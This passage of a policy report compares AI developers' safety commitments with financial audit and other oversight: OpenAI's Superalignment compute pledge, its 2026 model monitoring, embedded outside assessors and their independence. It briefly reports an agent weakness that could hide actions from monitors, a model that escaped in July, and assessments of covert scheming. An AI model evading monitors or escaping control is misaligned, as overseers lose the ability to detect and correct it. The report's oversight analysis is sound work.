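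A fixed amount is easy to check, but it may be far too small or more than anyone can use well. A duty to provide sufficient resources adapts to the danger, but someone has to decide what is sufficient. At a bank, the board approves the risk budget and a supervisor can object to it. The supervisor could object, for example, if the bank hired 50 traders and nobody to check their positions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also sets no amount, but its signatories undertake to give the people responsible for serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power.

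### The superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's task was to work out, within four years, how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that system's work, so the plan depended on the team getting the compute.

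OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", and a later passage added "over the next four years". It described the team as OpenAI's main bet in basic research, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

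The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra GPUs for new projects between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

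The public promise does not seem to have changed how OpenAI allocated compute internally. Leike's team had to ask for it like everyone else, and the executives who decided also had to supply other research and products. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

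On 17 May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. According to the news site OODA Loop, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time before they reached what he called a breaking point. The site also reported a team member's account that requests for compute were often refused. This person may have been one of the people who spoke to Kahn. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman, 2024). The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people.

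OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling more powerful ones. His account of their reply does not include any denial that the team had been short of compute.

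Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described the change as moving the researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them separate. In 2026, the company made much the same case for integrating safety staff into research. Integration may have helped the work, but it also made the spending harder to track, because there was no longer a single team whose compute could be compared with the amount promised. The company also lost expertise. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including John Schulman, another co-founder.

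Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both, and some may have had grievances. They agreed that compute was missing but disagreed about why. Five said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his seat on the board. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources also described Sutskever as the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its share, which would mean that the team's budget depended on his standing with executives. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement.

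### Testimony in 2026

Sworn evidence has since added little about the compute. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. She also said the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team and would dissolve the Superalignment team too. That date conflicts with the reports from May 2024, so either she or the reporter may have conflated two events. She left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted.

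In cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed computing power but did not think OpenAI's mission necessarily did. That view is in tension with OpenAI's superalignment plan, which relied on vast amounts of computing power for safety.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the outcome does not settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge. No public filing or testimony appears to show how much compute the team received.

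### How a 20% pledge can shrink

Even if OpenAI had delivered the compute, its wording allowed the team's share to shrink quickly, because "secured to date" tied the pledge to what the company had in July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that this capacity was 100 units, of which 20 were pledged, and that total capacity then grew 2.5-fold each year. The 20 units would be 8% of the total after one year, 3.2% after two and 1.3% after three. At that rate, OpenAI could have met the pledge in full by keeping 20 units running for the team throughout, and by mid-2026 been using almost 99% of its compute for other things.

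That is one of the more generous readings. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year followed by a large final instalment. The table shows the team's share of total capacity under each reading, using the same illustrative growth.

| Reading of the pledge | Mid-2023 (100 units) | Mid-2024 (250) | Mid-2025 (625) | Mid-2026 (1,563) |
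|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 20 units in total, 5 each year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year (2, 2, 2, 14) | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Journalists also read the pledge in different ways. The Decoder reported it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the computing power secured "over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of a growing total. OpenAI's wording does not support that reading, although many people probably understood the pledge that way.

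It is also unclear which teams' work counted toward the 20%. OpenAI promised the compute to an effort involving many teams, so it could argue that alignment research elsewhere in the company used some of it. It would have a weaker case for counting work on the safety of ChatGPT, because the announcement described the new effort as additional to that work.

If the pledge allowed OpenAI to deliver a large share of the computing power at the end of the four years, the company had not yet broken it when it closed the team, because the period runs until July 2027. There is no sign that OpenAI has made this argument. But a pledge offers very little protection if the company can close the team it was meant to supply without breaking it. OpenAI could have avoided most of the ambiguity by specifying the number of GPU-hours for each year, the work that counted towards it, and someone outside management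 to check.

### OpenAI's monitoring costs in 2026

OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026, when it expanded the monitoring of its own models after the Hugging Face attack. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models, not update them). The percentage varies considerably with the kind of work.

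OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

The 20% figure applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, but some coverage overstated it. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to policing models. If a developer had 1,000 units of compute and used 300 for monitored inference, monitoring would need about 60 more, or 6% of the total. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute the requirement covers.

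OpenAI quite possibly now uses more compute for safety than a narrow reading of the 2023 pledge required. In the illustration above, 20 units were still due in mid-2026, when capacity had reached 1,563. Monitoring would use that much if it covered 100 units of inference, or 6.4% of capacity. But that compute would be used to catch models misbehaving now, whereas Leike's team was trying to find out how to control systems that did not yet exist.

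OpenAI also put safety and alignment work first when it began moving its paused research jobs into scarce, more secure computing environments. It admitted that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders were willing to put safety ahead of other research that summer, but it does not show that they would have to do so again.

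### What other developers disclose

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, six times the size of the Superalignment team when it closed. Security work can stop a thief from copying a dangerous model or an agent from escaping a test, while reliability work mostly keeps the service running for paying customers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the total how many engineers were making Anthropic's models less dangerous. A transfer is also not a protected budget, because the managers who move engineers to security can usually move them back. The Responsible Scaling Officer has a duty to monitor resources, but this offers only limited protection because monitoring a budget is a weaker power than setting one.

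Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish the share of their staff or compute that goes to safety. Nor, it seems, does any frontier developer publish:

- its total compute and the part used for safety, measured in the same way each year;
- the number of people who assess risks, counted separately from those who build safeguards into products;
- how much compute its safety staff requested, how much they received, and who refused the rest.

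Developers can reasonably keep their total compute secret, since competitors could use it to estimate the size of the next model. That concern applies less to the share of safety staff's compute requests that was met. A developer could disclose that its safety staff had received 70% of the GPU-hours they asked for without revealing how many GPUs it owns. Staff might respond by asking for more than they needed, so the figure would be most useful alongside examples of the tests they had to drop. If OpenAI had published this figure in early 2024, the public would have learned of the Superalignment team's difficulties before Leike resigned.

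### A fixed share or a requirement for each run

A fixed share is a flawed target because it measures spending rather than safety. If a safety team with 20% of the compute found a way to run its tests with half as much, it would have to think of new experiments or leave the rest unused. A company could also meet the target by relabelling other work as safety, such as the training that makes a chatbot polite, without making anything safer. No one knows whether 20% is the right number, and OpenAI did not explain in its 2023 announcement why it had chosen it.

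A requirement attached to each training run avoids much of this. OpenAI requires monitoring on certain runs, whatever it costs. If its engineers halve the cost without weakening the monitoring, the company saves money and the protection stays the same. Constantin wrote that the 20% was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to, but it is an estimate of a cost, and a fall to 10% might mean that monitoring had become more efficient. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders could refuse compute to the Superalignment team and carry on with everything else. Under the 2026 rule, a shortage of compute for monitoring should delay the run itself. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, when its new safety and security requirements were in place.

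The weak point is that the developer writes the requirement and decides which runs it covers. A developer short of compute could weaken the monitoring, or judge that a model falls just below the level at which the rule applies. That misjudgment can be an honest mistake, as when OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped in July.

A rule about runs also cannot fund research that does not belong to any run. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Methods for aligning much more capable models may take years to develop, and no launch has to wait for them, so executives can postpone funding the work every quarter without breaking a rule. A reserved amount makes more sense here, despite the risk of waste, because nobody can yet list what the research will require.

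A developer could therefore use both approaches. The budget for each of its most dangerous runs would have to cover that run's safeguards, and a board committee would reserve a share of current computing capacity for long-term research each year. Directors would be poor judges of whether an experiment needed 500 GPUs or 5,000, but they could ask why researchers had received so little of what the company had promised. With such a committee, Leike's team could have appealed in early 2024 to someone other than the executives who were turning down its requests.

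## Outside review: financial audit and assessors of AI developers

A board committee that wants to know whether safety staff have enough computing power usually has to ask people who work for the company. In financial audit, directors and investors also get information about the company's finances from an outside firm. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have such a firm examine their accounts every year. The company pays for the audit, which gives the auditor an incentive to please it, and much of American audit law is meant to weaken that incentive. AI developers have also begun to let outsiders assess them, mostly on terms the developers set themselves.

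### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for those years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided to keep it, and thought its fees could eventually reach $100 million a year.

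An audit partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have put both kinds of income at risk. Andersen had also taken on some of Enron's internal audit work, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen auditor. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to how Enron recorded some of its deals, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

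A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had lost almost all its clients and staff.

### What makes a financial auditor independent

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, together with the rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote under it, responded to most of these pressures:

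- The audit committee of the client's board hires the auditor, sets its fee and settles its disagreements with management. The committee's members cannot accept consulting fees from the company.
- The auditor cannot sell the client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. The committee must approve in advance any services that remain legal, such as tax advice.
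- The partner who leads the audit must hand over to someone else after five years, and cannot return for another five.
- A member of the audit team must wait about a year before taking a top financial job at the client. Otherwise the audit firm loses its right to audit that client for a time.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms' work, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

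A company that dismisses its auditor must also announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the auditor in the previous two years. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. An auditor that discovers a serious illegal act must tell the board, and must report the act to the SEC if the board does not.

Some of these rules would have made little difference at Enron. David Duncan had led the audit only since 1997, so he would not have reached the five-year limit. Causey had left Andersen in 1991, so a one-year waiting period would have long expired. Enron already had an audit committee, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school. The ban on other services would have had more effect, removing part of the $27 million and stopping Andersen from doing Enron's internal audit. Public inspectors might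 also have asked why Andersen had sidelined Bass.

Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors and relied on inspections to limit the harm this causes. PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of audits, weighted towards the risky ones, and read the auditor's working papers to see whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 they found that the auditor had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

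An auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, so these percentages do not mean that 39% of the accounts were false. The percentages are still high for a profession with detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections. Embedded assessors at AI developers have no equivalent inspector, so nobody can calculate such a figure for them.

Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits even when the client pays. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States, including some whose home countries had barred the PCAOB's inspectors. Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that barred inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors take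 more care when someone may check their work.

Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision because it broke the rules for budget legislation. The board still inspects auditors, with a smaller budget for 2026.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

American audit reform changed many things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that came closer to doing so. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution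 regulator.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and put about half into a new system at random. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories, usually within weeks, and repeated the readings.
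- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but according to the engineers' readings, 59% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, as one would expect if they were choosing passing numbers instead of recording their measurements.

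Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems during the same period, presumably with the same equipment. They reported more honestly under the new system, in which someone else chose and paid them and might check their work. Incompetent or unusually dishonest auditors therefore do not fully explain the old system's false readings.

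Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the usual variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity or close it. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system received all of them. Random assignment alone may have achieved little, and the repeat readings may have produced most of the effect, which Lamoreaux's results make plausible. But Gujarat still offers a lesson for designing outside reviews of AI: an audit can be made nearly worthless when the client chooses and pays the reviewer and nobody checks the reviewer's work.

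A lottery is harder to justify for AI developers than for the factories, because evaluators are less interchangeable than pollution auditors. An organisation that studies the internal workings of models may know little about how to assess a company's incident response. A body outside the developers could instead match evaluators to tasks and pay them from a common fund. Repeat checks might be easier than in Gujarat, where a chimney's emissions change from week to week, because a developer can store a copy of the tested model and a second team can rerun a sample of the tests on it.

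### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose all four organisations. Their tasks and terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Payment | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Paid by OpenAI | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
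| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Paid by OpenAI | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Findings, except on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

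The payment terms come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), in Spanish. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to hold a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment is meant to cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model, which no assessor is examining yet. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not agreed on the scope.

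Within the one training run it reviews, METR can decide what to look for and how to test it. Its access includes copies of the model from different stages of training and records of suspicious behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. This is more freedom than a financial auditor would get from a client that wanted to limit questions to one subsidiary. But OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and a serious problem in another run would fall outside it.

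Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi, a newsletter on AI, quotes at length. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

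Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that her team ignored several alerts about a model. If she is not on the list of approved staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio. If she is on the list, Apollo can listen to her but can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may look for the alerts in the monitoring records if they fall within the agreed models and dates, but it cannot search the company's internal messages, where her colleagues probably discussed them. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

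Financial auditors also have clients who withhold evidence. An auditor that cannot get enough evidence says so in its opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept accounts with such an opinion. A client that keeps withholding documents therefore fails to file valid accounts and could eventually lose its stock market listing. If Apollo reports that OpenAI withheld something important, OpenAI may suffer some embarrassment but can keep releasing models.

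Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for often approving the members of assessors' teams as well as choosing whom they meet. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the agreements support the article's description. A company with secret technology has good reason to vet visitors, but it could let an outside body hear appeals against refusals. A developer could then exclude a security risk but not a researcher known for asking awkward questions.

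The terms are nonetheless better than those OpenAI offered earlier in 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. In July and August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now at least explain how redactions affect its findings.

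The pilot also shows what outsiders can find with good access to a company's code. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. A financial auditor normally returns the next year and can check whether the client has fixed its controls. An assessor on a short contract has no assurance of returning, and even an unpaid one needs the developer to invite it back.

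OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can speak directly to the assessors and read their full reports, according to Infobae. This resembles an auditor's access to the audit committee. It may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because OpenAI's committee otherwise depends mainly on management for evidence. But OpenAI does not appear to have given the committee the power to choose the assessors, set their fees or stop management from ending an assessor's contract. OpenAI could grant these powers without disclosing more confidential information.

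Goodfire would have the most difficulty meeting audit rules. It will help OpenAI debug and align models while assessing them, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That may well make the models safer, but an auditor could not design part of a client's financial system and then give an opinion on it. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is better regarded as a specialist contractor than as an independent reviewer.

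### The September pledges

Before these agreements, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more ambitious promise that his company would embed outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, and described "employee-like access".

An OpenAI employee working on the same questions as Apollo could message a colleague she had never met, read old discussions and follow a lead into another team's work. Apollo's researchers need OpenAI's agreement for most of this. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed reached a similar view. It is fair to compare Apollo's access with an employee's, although few employees at a large company can open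 every file, and "employee-like" never had a precise meaning.

According to ITPro, OpenAI's announcement says the assessments support a different promise, its commitments under the White House Accord, which are much less demanding about access. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for safety claims. That is probably true of the four topics OpenAI agreed to. However, no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the most serious question raised by its handling of the alerts before the Hugging Face attack.

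OpenAI's main defence is that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. Both companies are right that there are no agreed standards. An early pilot may reveal problems that standards written in advance would miss, and developers have reason to worry that an outsider will carry trade secrets to a rival.

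OpenAI described its approach to outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published seven principles for assessors, one of which is that the developer should have time to fix problems before publication. METR set out its own proposal in October, asking for access to code and infrastructure, including the code that trains models, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

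The lack of a standard can explain why Apollo has four months rather than six, but it only weakly explains why assessors cannot read internal messages, because Altman's pledge already implied an answer. OpenAI could have given Apollo supervised access to the channels where staff discussed a flagged model, excluding personnel matters and legal advice. Financial auditors read board minutes under duties of confidentiality, and companies have come to accept this.

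### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's pledge. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to watch models during training, speak to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. The promised access is broader than anything in OpenAI's agreements, but Anthropic was still working out the details when it announced the partnership.

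Accenture's independence is more doubtful than its access. Anthropic pays it directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. An Accenture evaluator who wrote a damaging report about Anthropic's models could hurt colleagues whose job is to help clients use them. Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. It had broken away before Enron's collapse and took no part in the audit, but its managers should recognise this kind of conflict of interest.

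On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that an evaluator should not belong to or answer to a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports both the letter and Anthropic's view that, in the long term, evaluation should be funded from pooled or government sources. That would be close to the Gujarat arrangement, but Anthropic is starting with a version of the old one.

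The company has reasons for this, as no central fund exists and few organisations could put a large team inside an AI developer within months. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* also reports that the deal is not exclusive. Anthropic promised to add other evaluators and was discussing work with METR that METR would fund itself.

Assessors who refuse developers' money can still face doubts about their independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small, so evaluators and developers' employees often know each other, and people move between evaluators and developers. A waiting period before assessors can join a developer they have assessed would help. OpenAI's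 agreements include a protocol on conflicts and "cool off periods", which suggests the company has accepted this principle.

### The White House Accord, laws and bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed on 29 September, has four layers of control. The developer monitors what its models can do and whether they follow human intentions, and an internal team checks the controls. The other two layers are an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) and an independent board committee.

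These layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The signatories choose the auditor, and the auditor reports bad findings to the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her criticism holds. Anthropic could satisfy the accord by using Accenture, and another signatory could satisfy it by hiring a much smaller firm to examine one set of documents.

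In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that could pose the most serious risks. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and when the developer looked for evaluators early enough but could not find suitable ones. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds no suitable evaluators must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

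The developer chooses the evaluator under both the code and the accord. Under the code, however, the developer sends the evaluator's reports to the European Commission as part of its evidence, and the Commission can demand changes or restrict the model. A developer that chooses an undemanding evaluator may have to defend that choice to the Commission.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What follows a bad finding |
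|---|---|---|
| American financial audit | The client's audit committee | The SEC may not accept the accounts |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | The regulator can penalise the factory |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | The board committee can see it, and the company decides |
| White House Accord | The developer | Internal teams respond and a board committee oversees them |
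| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer must consider it, and the Commission can intervene |

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require an audit. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol in a state agency's public registry before carrying out audits required by state law. It also proposed a way to report auditors' misconduct. A registry can expose an auditor with a bad record, but the client still chooses which registered auditor to hire.

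Illinois SB 315 deals with developers' audit duties. OpenAI and Anthropic can still cancel their voluntary audit programmes when they become inconvenient, which a legal duty would prevent. But factories in Gujarat were legally required to hire auditors, and the audits produced false readings for years. A legal duty is much more useful if someone other than the developer selects the auditor, or if a public inspector repeats some of the work.

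Two bills in Congress would give developers very different degrees of control over outside review. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance of AI. Developers would still choose their own assessors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers could not choose a different reviewer, and would have to take part before deploying an advanced system or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Neither bill appears to have become law.

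### Assurance levels

An "independent audit" of an AI developer could mean two weeks of tests on a finished product or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute that promotes such audits.

Level 1 is a limited assessment over a fixed period, similar to what developers already commission. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the organisation as well as its models. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification. Level 4 is meant to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, so that governments could rely on it in an international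 agreement. Level 4 would need technical methods that do not yet exist.

OpenAI's agreements do not fit neatly into one level. Apollo will see unreleased models and training records, which goes beyond an ordinary product test, but it has a fixed period in which to answer a short list of questions. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had four assessors might assume that together they had examined the whole company. Stating a level would make that mistake less likely.

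An assurance level mostly measures how much access an auditor has, which does not ensure that the auditor is honest. Auditors in Gujarat could measure emissions directly at a plant's chimney and still report a false reading that suited the plant. A level 2 audit by a company with a large stake in the developer's sales might deserve less trust than a level 1 audit by a company with no such stake. Any published level should therefore come with the auditor's name, its source of funding, its other business with the developer and the name of whoever selected it.

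### Internal audit

Unlike outside assessors, an internal audit team stays in the company, so it can check the same control every few months. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that such a team could identify weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that it would slow the company down, that senior managers could capture it, and that its quality would depend on its staff.

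*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues, divides the design of such a function into four questions. A developer has to decide whether auditors examine its models, the systems built around them or the governance of the whole company. It can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. It must also decide how often they carry out audits and how much sensitive information they can see.

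OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity would be a good place for an internal auditor to start. She could draw 50 alerts from the past quarter, check the times in the logs, count how often staff met the deadline, and ask who had approved the exceptions. She would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous, a question for which there are no agreed tests. If she reported to the Safety and Security Committee, its members would learn about a missed deadline from someone outside the team that missed it.

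She would need to know how training runs and monitoring systems work, and few people do. Combining a few permanent auditors with outside specialists would ease the shortage and bring in people who do not depend on the company for promotion. But under the audit rules written after Enron, a firm that supplied those specialists could not also act as the external auditor. Anthropic would have to choose whether it wanted Accenture to supply specialists or to be its external auditor.

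## Confidential safety reporting in aviation and in AI development

Employees often notice a hazard first, and whether they report it depends on what they expect to happen next. An internal auditor who counts missed deadlines in a log will not learn from it that an engineer thought a test was dangerous and kept quiet. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to avoid delaying the launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter to Sam Altman in which 20 House Democrats cited a New York Times report on the warnings.

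If this account is right, the employees took their concern to people who also had to meet a schedule. Since 1976, American aviation workers have been able to report hazards outside both their company and its regulator, through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the pilots took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet straight away. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

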